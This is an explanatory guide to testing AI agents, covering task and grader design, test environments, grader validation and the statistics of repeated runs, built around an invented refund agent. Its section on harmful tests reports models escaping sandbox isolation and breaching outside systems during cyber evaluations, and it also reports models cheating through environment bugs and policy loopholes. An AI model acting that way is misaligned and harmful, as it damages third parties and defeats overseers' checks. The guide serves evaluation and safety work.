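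Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* describes a task that the model was marked as failing because the benchmark did not anticipate its solution. A customer wants to change a basic economy flight, which the airline's policy does not allow. However, the policy lets any passenger change cabin and lets passengers in higher cabins change flights, so the model proposed upgrading the ticket first and then changing the flight. The post calls this solution legitimate, but adds that in other contexts such a workaround could count as gaming the rules.

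The model's system card, a longer technical report, is less favourable. In it, Anthropic says that the model followed the letter of the policy to reach an outcome the policy was meant to prevent. Anthropic also describes a second loophole, in which the model cancelled the ticket and booked a new one. The behaviour stopped when Anthropic stated in the policy that the aim was to prevent flight changes by any route.

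The example supports Anthropic's advice less than it first appears to. The grader failed Opus 4.5 because the expected result was a refusal, not because the model called tools in the wrong order. A team that graded only results would have made the same mistake if it had also expected a refusal. The case does show that a test's author can be wrong about the correct answer, and that the error can be large. After Anthropic corrected several faults in the airline tasks, including the loopholes, Opus 4.5's score rose from 70.1% to 87.8%. The score of the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose only from 70% to 77.4%.

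### Google's case for checking steps

Mullen and Gunderman, engineers at Google, recommend tests that check for particular actions during a run, such as a coding agent running the validator after changing a build file, or asking a question when the request is unclear. In their sample code, a user asks about the weather in Mountain View, and the test fails if the agent answers without searching the web. A test of the final result might miss the skipped search, since an agent that guesses "sunny" in California will often be right.

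This kind of test shows which behaviour has changed, which is some of the information that a pass rate lacks. But it can also fail a run that took a valid route. If the team later gave the agent a dedicated weather tool, a run that used it would fail the sample test, even though its answer would be at least as well founded.

The two companies' headline advice differs, but both would accept a required step in some cases. Mullen and Gunderman warn against fixed tool sequences for complex tasks, where they suggest looser checks on the outcome, but they regard step checks and full benchmarks as complementary. Anthropic's own sample refund task requires a call to the identity tool. The practical problem is therefore to decide which steps to require.

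### The refund agent under three kinds of check

Invariants are one way to do this, because they restrict the route without prescribing it. The next table applies three kinds of check to six invented runs. Four concern the kettle, for which no refund is due, and in one of those the agent refunds it by mistake. The other two concern the customer whom the shop owes $40.

The result check passes if the agent issued the correct refund, or none if none was due, and sent a correct final message. The sequence check requires the agent to find the customer, verify her identity, read an order, read the policy, issue a refund if one is due, and write to her, in that sequence. It covers the names of the tools but not which order the agent opened. The two invariants from earlier forbid a refund before the identity check and a refund on an order more than 30 days old.

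| Run | Deserves to | Result check | Sequence check | Invariants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle: opens the lamp's order and pays $80 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Kettle: reads the policy before the order, then refuses | Pass | Pass | Fail (wrong) | Pass |
| $40 owed: pays without the identity check | Fail | Pass (wrong) | Fail | Fail |
| $40 owed: refuses to pay | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass (wrong) |
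| Kettle: skips the identity check, discusses the order, then refuses | Fail | Pass (wrong) | Fail | Pass (wrong) |
| Kettle: opens the lamp's order, misreads 8 June as 8 May, then refuses | Fail | Pass (wrong) | Pass (wrong) | Pass (wrong) |

A team that requires both a correct result and unbroken invariants judges the first four runs correctly. It accepts the harmless change of order, which the sequence check rejects, and it catches the payment made without an identity check, which the result check misses. It needs both requirements, because an agent that refused every refund would never break either invariant.

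The fifth run passes because nobody wrote a rule against what the agent did. The agent pays nothing, but it discloses the customer's purchases and their dates to someone whose identity it has not checked. An additional invariant, that the agent discloses no account details before checking identity, would catch this. Teams can write such rules only for dangers they have thought of, and Cao and colleagues note that their own policy checks do not cover the unwritten norms that experienced staff follow.

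In the sixth run, two mistakes cancel out. The agent looks at the wrong order and misreads its date, so it reaches the correct refusal without breaking any rule. In the next case, it may open the wrong order again but read the date correctly, and so give the wrong answer. The team could require the agent to open order 1041 before it answers, but that is safe only if every acceptable way of handling the request includes this step. The requirement would wrongly fail an agent that had found the kettle's date in the list of orders on the customer's account.

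More varied tasks can expose the same weakness without checking the agent's route. Suppose a second task swaps the dates, so that the kettle is 12 days old and the lamp is 49 days old. An agent that opens the lamp's order and reads it correctly will now refuse a refund the shop owes, so it will fail the result check.

Checking an invariant also reveals little about where a fault began. The payment at step 5 would break the 30-day rule whether the agent had opened the wrong order at step 3 or misread the policy at step 4. The check is enough to block the payment, but repairing the agent requires knowing which earlier step went wrong.

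The wording of the invariants matters as much here as it did for the airline. If the refund agent may not refund an old order but can issue store credit, it could give the kettle's owner an $80 voucher without violating either invariant. To prevent this, the shop has to forbid any compensation for an order more than 30 days old, and the check has to cover vouchers as well as payments.

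## Building tasks, test environments and graders

A team can test its refund agent only on requests that somebody has written down, so it starts by writing a list of tasks. It also needs an environment where the agent can act without affecting real customers, and graders to judge each run. A fault in the tasks, environment or graders can change the score as easily as a fault in the agent.

### Collecting and writing the tasks

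Anthropic advises teams to start with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. A small set is enough at first because each change to a new agent tends to have a large effect. Teams can find tasks in the checks that developers already make by hand before a release, the bug tracker and the support queue, starting with the failures that hurt users most. A team that waits to write tasks until its agent is in wide use has to infer its success criteria from a live system.

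For the refund agent, the kettle complaint would be an obvious first task. The team would save the customer's message, copy her account and both orders into a test database, and fix the test's date at 20 June. If the test used the current date instead, the lamp order would also be more than 30 days old after 8 July, and an agent that opened the wrong order would still reach the right answer.

Next, the team writes down what counts as success. Anthropic's standard is that two experts in the field, working separately, would reach the same verdict on a run and could pass the task themselves. If the refund policy doesn't cover goodwill vouchers, the experts might disagree about whether to pass an agent that offers the kettle's owner one. The team has to state whether vouchers are allowed in the policy that the agent reads, because the agent can't see a rule that exists only in the grader.

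*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) gives reviewers a rule for deciding whether the agent or the task is at fault. The agent cannot see the tests, so it must be able to find everything it needs in the instructions, the files provided or the standard knowledge of the field. The agent is at fault if it forgets a requirement stated in the instructions, but the task is at fault if the requirement appears only in the tests, even when the agent's work had other defects. Anthropic gives an example from Terminal-Bench, where a task could ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests looked for it in one particular place.

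### Checking that a task can be passed and failed

Each task also needs a reference solution, a correct piece of work that passes every grader. This shows that the task can be solved and that the graders accept correct work. For the kettle task, the good run from the original example could be the reference solution. If a strong model fails a task every time over many runs, Anthropic recommends checking the task for faults before blaming the model.

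A reference solution can also be wrong. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) lists errors in the reference solution, such as wrong logic or a mismatched format, as one category of defect in agent tests. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) examines tests based on written policies and traces errors that the reference answer shares with the check that replays it. If the author of the kettle task misread the limit as 60 days, she would write a reference run that pays $80 and a grader that expects the payment, so the reference run would pass. A colleague who works out the expected result from the policy, without seeing her answer, would probably find the mistake.

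The team should also try an agent that does nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a test that an agent could pass by returning nothing, even though such an agent can't look up information or interpret ticket rules. The kettle task would have the same weakness if it checked only that no refund exists, because an agent that crashed at step 1 would pass.

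The same paper gives two conditions for a sound test. The first is task validity, which means that an agent succeeds at the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. A task violates this condition if it requires a script to be put in a particular location but doesn't state the location, because a capable agent can then fail. The second is outcome validity, which means that the grader passes a run if and only if the agent succeeded. A grader that rejects a correct answer because of its format violates this condition.

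### Cases where the agent should not act

A task set needs cases where the agent should hold back as well as cases where it should act. If the correct outcome of every task is a refund, any change that makes the agent issue refunds more readily will raise its score. Anthropic faced this problem when it tested web search in its Claude app. It wrote some questions that call for a search, such as the weather, and others that the model should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. Finding the right balance took many rounds of changes to both the prompts and the tests.

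The most useful test cases for the refund agent come in pairs that differ by a single fact. In one pair, the first order could be 30 days old and the second 31 days old. An agent that treats them alike has either ignored the date or misread the limit. Another pair could differ only in whether the customer enters the right identity code.

### New abilities and old ones

Anthropic separates capability tests, which cover things the agent cannot yet do well, from regression tests, which check that it can still do what it did before. Capability tests should start with a low pass rate, to leave room for improvement, while regression tests should stay near 100%.

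A single average over old and new tasks can hide regressions. Suppose the refund agent has 40 old tasks and 10 new ones, and passes all 40 old tasks and 2 of the new ones. After an update, it passes 38 old tasks and 4 new ones. The total is 42 out of 50 both times, but the agent now fails at two kinds of request it used to handle.

As the agent masters the new tasks, the team moves them into the regression set and writes harder ones, because a set that the agent passes completely can no longer measure improvement. Qodo, a company that makes code-review software, was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because its single-attempt coding tests didn't measure the model's gains on longer tasks.

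### The test environment

Every run should start from a fresh copy of the environment. If one run refunds the kettle and the next uses the same database, the second agent will find the order already refunded. Leftover data can also help an agent. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the code history left by earlier runs. Sharing resources can also make runs fail together. If ten runs fail because one machine ran out of memory, the team has seen one machine fault, not ten failures by the agent.

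The agent should also run in the same harness as in live use, with the same instructions, tools and limits. The team can choose one of three arrangements for each tool.

| Tools | What the agent reaches | Main advantage | What the test can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | A program or another model that makes up the replies | Cheap, repeatable, and able to produce rare events on demand | Ways in which the real service behaves differently |
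| Sandboxed | Real software on an isolated computer | Real files, programs and error messages | Trouble with outside services, and holes in the isolation |
| Live | The real service | Closest to actual use | Whether a change in the score comes from the agent or from the service |

If a simulated payment service always responds immediately, tests won't show what the refund agent does when the real service is slow. It might pay the customer twice. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* points out a drawback of using live websites instead, which is that tasks change in difficulty as the sites change, for example when more of them add puzzles to block automated visitors. A sensible test environment for the refund agent would combine a sandboxed copy of the order database, a simulated payment service with occasional delays, and an outbox that stores messages without sending them.

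### When a test does harm

An agent under test can act on anything it can reach, so a test can do real damage. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that this had happened during tests of how well their models could carry out cyberattacks. Both companies had run the models with reduced safeguards to measure what the models could do.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) instead describes a configuration mistake that left a partner's test environment connected to the internet, while the instructions told the models that they had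 no access. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of outside organisations.

Anthropic later found a fourth incident that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or greater severity. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, partly because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. But after further experiments, it concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real and had been willing to risk harm to finish a task. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about its models' beliefs based on what they wrote.

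Both companies changed how they test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers of unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow these practices:

- run cyber tests without internet access by default, and verify this before every evaluation;
- confirm that each task is solvable in principle;
- state the limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access");
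- monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run, and end a run that goes outside its limits.

The third practice addresses a false belief that the tests had encouraged. A model told "you do not have internet access" may assume that a real website is part of the exercise. An instruction to stay off the internet still applies if somebody has left the connection open.

OpenAI introduced more isolated sandboxes and tighter controls on internet access. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now requires monitoring of their written reasoning in all tests that involve tools. It is also setting clearer rules on who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity more than a day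 before the models breached Hugging Face.

The missing safeguards also affect what the tests measured. OpenAI later built a test of how readily a model tries to compromise infrastructure during such an exercise, and found that the rate can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with the public ChatGPT product's harness and instructions. A test of the bare model is therefore weak evidence of how often the released product would misbehave. Testers can still use it to judge how strong the containment needs to be, since the test runs without those protections.

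Impossible tasks made the danger worse. The evaluation behind the OpenAI incident had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. During the incident, the agents exchanged messages about their work, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among those 198. Anthropic likewise warns that agents often look for another way when a target is offline or a task has no solution.

A tester may still want an impossible task, to see whether the agent stops. Anthropic's pre-release tests now include a misconfigured exercise that can't be solved within the permitted limits. OpenAI is extending its use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. An ordinary grader would fail an agent that stops, and in training that would teach the model to keep trying. The kettle request is a harmless version of the same test, because the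 customer asks for something the agent isn't allowed to give and the agent should refuse.

Simulation makes the results of these tests harder to interpret. When Anthropic recreated one of its incidents with simulated systems, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, and only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about how far the figures apply to real systems. Testing with live access avoids this uncertainty, but the model's actions can then do real harm. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it access.

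Even a refund agent can do harm during testing if its test environment holds a working payment key or real customers' addresses. The team should remove both, then confirm from inside the environment that no payment or message can get out. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* also recommends a "stand-down drill" before an agent gets any access. Testers order the agent to stop, then verify that it has ceased all activity and can no longer reach any system. The article advises running the drill on agents that work as a team, because tests of single agents can miss what several can do together.

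### Code, model and human graders

| Grader | Best suited to | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Database contents, amounts, tool calls, time limits | Fast, cheap, gives the same verdict every time | Rejects valid answers in an unexpected form |
| Language model | Wording, explanations, open-ended work | Flexible, handles large numbers of runs | Verdicts vary, and need checking against people |
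| Person | Disputed cases, expert judgement, checking the other graders | Closest to what users and experts think | Slow and expensive |

Anthropic recommends grading with code wherever it is sufficient, with a model where the judgement requires one, and with people mainly to check the code and model graders. For instance, developers should use code to check whether a refund exists, but code cannot easily assess whether a message explains a refusal clearly.

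Model graders can favour longer answers, answers in a particular position and text they wrote themselves, and their verdicts shift with the wording of the instructions (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026, *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*). Anthropic suggests having the model judge each quality in a separate call and letting it answer "Unknown" when it lacks the evidence. Without that option, it may invent a reason for its verdict.

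### A full set of graders for the refund agent

For the kettle task, the team could combine four graders.

| Grader | Made with | Passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome check | Code, after the run | The database shows no new refund, voucher or other credit for this customer, and the outbox holds a message to her |
| Identity invariant | Code, at every step | No payment or credit comes before the identity tool has returned a match |
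| 30-day invariant | Code, at every step | Every payment or credit names an order, and the shop's database dates that order no more than 30 days before the run |
| Rubric | Language model, one question at a time | The answer to all four questions below is yes |

The rubric asks:

1. Did the agent tell the customer that it would not refund the kettle?
2. Did it give the kettle's order date, 2 May, and the 30-day limit as the reason?
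3. Was everything else it told her true, with no promise that the policy forbids?
4. Did it wait for the identity check to succeed before it mentioned her purchases or their dates?

The model that applies the rubric receives the trajectory and the true order dates from the shop's database, so it doesn't have to rely on what the agent reported. A run passes only if it passes all four graders, and a person reviews any "Unknown" result.

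The original bad run fails the outcome check and the 30-day invariant. An agent that does nothing fails because it leaves no message. Earlier checks missed the run in which two mistakes about the lamp's order led to a correct refusal. This set catches it, because the agent would now give the customer the wrong date and fail the second question. The team must add to the agent's instructions that a refusal has to state the order date, since it would be unfair to grade the agent on a requirement it had no way to know.

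The task in which the shop owes a customer $40 can use the same two invariants. Its outcome check would instead require exactly one refund, of $40, on the right order, and its first two rubric questions would be whether the agent reported that refund correctly.

Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several parts, because an agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund is better than one that fails immediately. But using partial credit to decide whether a run passes is risky. Suppose each of the four graders is worth 25 points and a run needs 75 to pass. An agent that pays the $40 refund without checking the customer's identity but does everything else properly would pass. Partial scores are more useful as a separate measure of progress, while the release decision depends on passing every check.

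### How Nubank checked its model graders

The fourth grader is only as good as the model it uses. Gupta and colleagues describe how Nubank, a financial company with more than 100 million users, checked the model graders for an agent that answers questions about bank card delivery. Three analysts who knew the business labelled each case in five sets of examples as good or bad and explained why. The majority label served as the correct answer. The graders all used GPT-4.1-mini, first with a short human-written prompt and then with an improved one.

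The team improved the prompts with an optimiser called GEPA. A second model, GPT-5.1, proposed new wording based on the grader's mistakes and the analysts' explanations. The optimiser kept the versions that did best, and the team measured final accuracy on the 30% of cases it had held back. The table gives the share of those cases on which the grader matched the analysts.

| What the grader checked | Labelled cases | Always guessing the commoner label | First prompt | Improved prompt |
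|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card delivery data | 816 | 56.6% | 58.1% | 73.0% |
| Failure to reissue a card | 888 | 51.1% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Conciseness | 246 | 51.1% | 74.0% | 76.9% |
| Verification of customer input | 90 | 77.8% | 68.9% | 88.9% |

The first prompt was barely better than giving every case the same label on card delivery data, and it was worse on customer input. Both prompts would probably have looked reasonable to a reader, and Nubank found the faults only because it had human labels to compare with.

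But the result for customer input rests on only 27 cases (30% of 90), which is very little evidence. The improved prompt was right on about 24 of them, and constant guessing on 21. Gupta and colleagues report a margin of error of zero for the prompt's 88.9% accuracy, but that margin covers only variation between repeated runs on the same cases.

Even the improved grader for card delivery data was wrong on more than a quarter of cases. Errors at that rate make real differences between agents look smaller. Suppose a grader is right 73% of the time about good runs and bad runs alike. An agent that actually succeeds in 90% of runs would appear to succeed in 68%, and one that succeeds in 80% would appear to succeed in 64%, so a real gap of ten points would look like less than five.

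Nubank also measured whether different models, given the same prompt, reached the same verdicts. It used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which two judges agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each judge uses each label. If two judges each pass half the runs, they would agree on 50% by chance. If they agree on 80%, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance.

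On the check for failures to reissue a card, kappa between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini was 0.00 with the first prompt and 0.745 with the improved one. The first value was zero because GPT-4.1-mini gave every case the same label, so its agreement with any other judge could only equal chance. But the table shows GPT-4.1-mini scoring 77.8% on this check with its first prompt, and a judge that used only one label would have scored about 51%. The two measurements therefore probably differed in their prompt or their cases.

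Model graders can agree with each other and still be wrong, because they can share a mistake. Their grades still need to be compared with people's, and people need checking too. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), an audit of a data-engineering test, measured agreement between reviewers on a sample of 50 results. A version of kappa for several judges was 0.851 when the reviewers decided whether the agent or the test was at fault, and 0.755 when they chose the exact cause from 14 categories. If a team's own experts agree much less than this, the team should rewrite the rubric before blaming the model grader.

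### How faulty tests change a score

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on it and later 95%, with no change to the model. Anthropic attributes the increase to fixes to the tasks and grading and to a less restrictive scaffold. The benchmark's maintainers report in *CORE-Bench is solved* that replacing their standard scaffold, CORE-Agent, with Anthropic's Claude Code raised the score from 42% to 78%. Correcting the grades on eight tasks and removing a ninth then raised it to 95%.

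The scaffold therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the rise, but it did not help every model.

| Model | With CORE-Agent | With Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | Almost 10 points lower |

Opus 4.1 looks clearly better than Opus 4.5 with CORE-Agent, but worse with Claude Code. The maintainers were unsure why, but suggested that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or that detailed instructions that helped weaker models may hinder stronger ones. A team that compares models in a harness it won't use in practice could easily choose the wrong one.

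The grading faults arose because the maintainers ran each task three times by hand and accepted only answers within the range that those runs predicted. When all three runs gave exactly the same number, the range had no width, so the grader rejected answers with tiny rounding differences. In Anthropic's example, an answer of 96.12 failed because the expected answer was 96.124991… Other tasks had more than one valid reading, and the one task that the maintainers removed depended on a dataset that had disappeared from the web.

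Nobody noticed these faults when the best agents scored about 20%, because few agents got far enough to encounter them. A team should therefore expect to find new faults in its tests as its agent improves, particularly among the last tasks the agent still fails.

Somebody has to read the failed runs to find broken tasks and faulty graders. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reviews 150 failed runs from five benchmarks in a useful order. The reviewers, which were two language models, first decide whether each run shows a real failure by the agent, a grader that rejected good work, a broken task, or too little evidence to tell. Only the real failures go on to a diagnosis of what the agent did wrong.

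Reviewing only failed runs biases the score upward, because it can only turn failures into passes. The CORE-Bench maintainers corrected answers that their grader had wrongly rejected, and *ELT-Bench-Verified* examined the tasks that one agent failed. Neither procedure would find runs that wrongly passed. Teams should also review a sample of passing runs with the same care, especially if the agent might have cheated.

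How evaluators treat cheating can matter more than any other scoring choice. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy the task did not allow. The model did this more often than any other public model METR had tested in its standard harness.

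| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. Counting an attempt as a failure means assuming that the model could not have solved the task honestly, and nobody knows whether that is true. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it did not do.

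A team can prevent some of this when it builds the test. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), the agent that tries to improve a scientific model cannot access the final test data, and a separate agent calculates the score with standard code. Another agent, which the researchers checked against human judgement, reads every trajectory for signs of cheating. The refund agent should likewise be unable to access the expected result or the graders' code.

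The team should also state in the instructions which shortcuts the agent may not take, since METR believes the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often models cheat. The team should decide how to count cheating before it sees any results. If it suspects that the choice of rule will affect the results, it can score the same runs under all three rules, as METR did. When the scores differ as widely as METR's, more runs of the same tasks will not resolve the difference, and the team has to close the loopholes and test again.

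## How many runs a release decision needs

Even with sound tasks and graders, a team has a sampling problem, because the same agent can pass a task in one run and fail it in the next. If the refund agent passes the kettle task once, its pass rate on that task might be 99% or only 40%.

### Why the same agent passes and fails the same task

A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and the software that runs the model usually draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw departs from the most likely token. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, yet identical runs often produce different text. This happens because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how a server groups its requests, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first.

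Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much coding agents' scores vary between runs. They combined three models with two harnesses and two temperature settings, and ran each combination ten times through the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which ask an agent to fix reported problems in real software. The gap between a combination's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the variation.

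In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the model produced the same first 93 tokens, then slightly different wording. One run then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task. Runs typically separated within the first 1% of the trajectory, leaving many later steps in which a small difference could grow. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test on business software, one agent scored between 0 and 0.679 in three runs of the same task from the same starting state.

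Lowering the temperature is a poor way to reduce variation between runs because it changes the agent. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, one model solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns that a lower temperature can turn uncertain tasks into consistent passes or failures, which repeated runs cannot average out. The temperature in tests, like the rest of the harness, should match live use.

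### At least one success, or success every time

Two measures describe what happens over several runs. The examples assume that every run has a 75% chance of success.

| Measure | Meaning | With three runs | Suitable products |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@k | Chance that at least one of k runs succeeds | 1 − 0.25³ = 98% | Tools that can try several times and keep a result that works |
| pass^k | Chance that all k runs succeed | 0.75³ = 42% | Agents that customers expect to work every time |

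A coding agent can be judged by pass@k if automatic tests pick out the good patch and the bad ones do no harm. The refund agent has to be judged by pass^k, because the shop can't let it make three payments and keep the best one.

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k with the simulated customer-service tasks described earlier. If a task succeeds in c of n runs, the estimates are

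pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

and the tester averages them over all tasks. If the kettle task succeeds in 8 of 10 runs, its estimated pass^3 is 56/120, or 47%.

Pass^k, the chance that an agent passes a task in all k runs, has to be calculated for each task and then averaged across tasks. Suppose one agent has a 75% chance of passing each task, and another always passes three-quarters of the tasks and never passes the rest. Both average 75% on a single run, but pass^3 is 42% for the first and 75% for the second. Real agents fall in between. In one harness, a model tested by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% all five times. If every task had been equally hard, the last two figures would have been 88% and 0.5%.

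When τ-bench appeared, GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of retail tasks in a single run, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight runs of a task, was about 25%. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, lists Qwen3.8 Max first on the banking test in the newer τ³-bench with 51.3%, ahead of Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. Scores on the banking test have risen since Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, said about 63 points of improvement remained.

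The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. On CAR-bench, which ranks agents by pass^3, GPT-5.2 scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on a single attempt (0.68 to 0.67), but Opus 4.6 scored higher on pass^3 (0.58 to 0.53). *SEATauBench* (2026) measures consistency by dividing pass^k by the single-attempt score. By that measure, GPT-5.2 would score about 0.78 and Opus 4.6 about 0.87.

### Whether agents have become more reliable

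Pass^k mixes ability with consistency. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, try to separate them with twelve measures in four groups:

- consistency, or whether repeated runs give similar results, take similar routes and cost similar amounts;
- robustness to broken tools, changed data formats and reworded requests;
- predictability, or whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results;
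- safety, meaning how often the agent breaks rules and how serious the breaches are.

One study ran 15 models, released from early 2024 to mid-2026, five times on each task. It used tasks from GAIA and 26 of the 50 tasks in τ-bench's airline set, leaving out the other 24 because an earlier audit had found errors in them. Overall reliability improved only slightly over the two years, rising moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Agents handled tool faults better than reworded requests, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones.

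One measure of consistency averages (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is a task's pass rate. Five passes in five runs score 1, four score 0.36, and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, so a team needs the pass rate to interpret the score. Five runs are also few for estimating consistency, because a task with a true pass rate of 50% should score 0 but scores 0.2 on average over five runs.

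Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average could hide a rare disaster. They suggest that an organisation set minimum levels for consistency and safety before an agent moves beyond its pilot. Their results cover two benchmarks with one harness each, so they are of little use for choosing those levels.

### Did the new version get worse?

Suppose the refund agent passes 90% of runs and the shop wants to know whether an update has reduced that to 85%. The team first accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and asks for an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The second figure is the test's power. The number of independent runs needed for each version is

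n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% level and 80% power. Here the formula gives 7.85 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or about 680 runs per version. A team that tests only for a decline, and ignores improvements, can replace 1.96 with 1.64 and needs about 540.

| Change in pass rate | Independent runs per version |
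|---|---|
| 90% to 88% | About 3,840 |
| 90% to 85% | About 680 |
| 90% to 80% | About 200 |
| 90% to 60% | About 30 |
| 40% to 80% | About 20 |

The last row shows why the 20 to 50 tasks that Anthropic recommends can be enough at first, while changes have large effects. The same set is nearly useless for detecting a small drop in a mature agent's success rate. With 50 runs per version, the chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 85% is about 12%, so "no significant difference" would be weak evidence that the update is safe.

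The formula is less accurate for small sets of tasks. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) note that most published error bars for model tests rely on large-sample approximations. For 20 tasks, an exact method is safer and would require a few more runs than the table gives.

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", to pass and fail. An agent passes if the whole confidence interval for its pass rate lies at or above the required level, and fails if the whole interval lies below it. For example, if the required level is 85% and the agent succeeds in 90% of its test runs, the 95% interval after 50 runs is 79% to 96%, so the verdict is inconclusive. It is still inconclusive after 100 runs, but after 200 the lower end of the interval is just above 85%, and the agent passes.

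A team can use fewer runs by testing both versions on the same tasks. Some tasks are hard for both versions, and comparing results task by task removes much of the variation this causes. If the versions' results have a correlation of 0.5, running each version once on about 350 different tasks compares them about as precisely as 680 runs per version on separate tasks.

In this invented comparison, both versions attempt 300 tasks once:

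| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 246 | 24 |
| Old version fails | 9 | 21 |

The totals are 270 passes against 255, a difference that narrowly misses the 5% level if the tester treats the two sets of runs as unrelated. McNemar's test uses only the 33 tasks on which the versions disagree:

χ² = (|24 − 9| − 1)² / (24 + 9) = 5.9

This exceeds 3.84, the threshold at the 5% level, so the same 600 runs now show that the new version is worse.

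### Do repeated runs count as independent?

Suppose the team has only 50 tasks and runs each one ten times. It has 500 results, but ten runs of an easy task will mostly agree, and so will ten runs of a hard one. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. With n tasks and T runs of each, the equivalent number of independent runs is

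nT / [1 + (T − 1)ρ]

If ρ is 0.5, the 500 runs carry the information of 500/5.5, or about 91. The next table keeps ρ at 0.5.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Equivalent independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 91 |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 99 |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 167 |
| 250 | 2 | 500 | 333 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 500 |

No matter how many times the team repeats its 50 tasks, it can't get more information than 100 independent runs would give. New tasks add more information than repeats, if they are written with the same care.

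A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran GAIA questions 64 times each with two models and found values from 0.304 to 0.774. They treat a high value as a good sign because it means the agent behaves consistently on each task, but that consistency also means each repeat adds less information. One of their margin-of-error formulas still counts every run as independent, which Miller warns against.

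Rewording one request ten times creates a similar problem, since the ten versions are not ten separate tasks. Miller found that error bars on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, became three times wider once he grouped the questions by passage.

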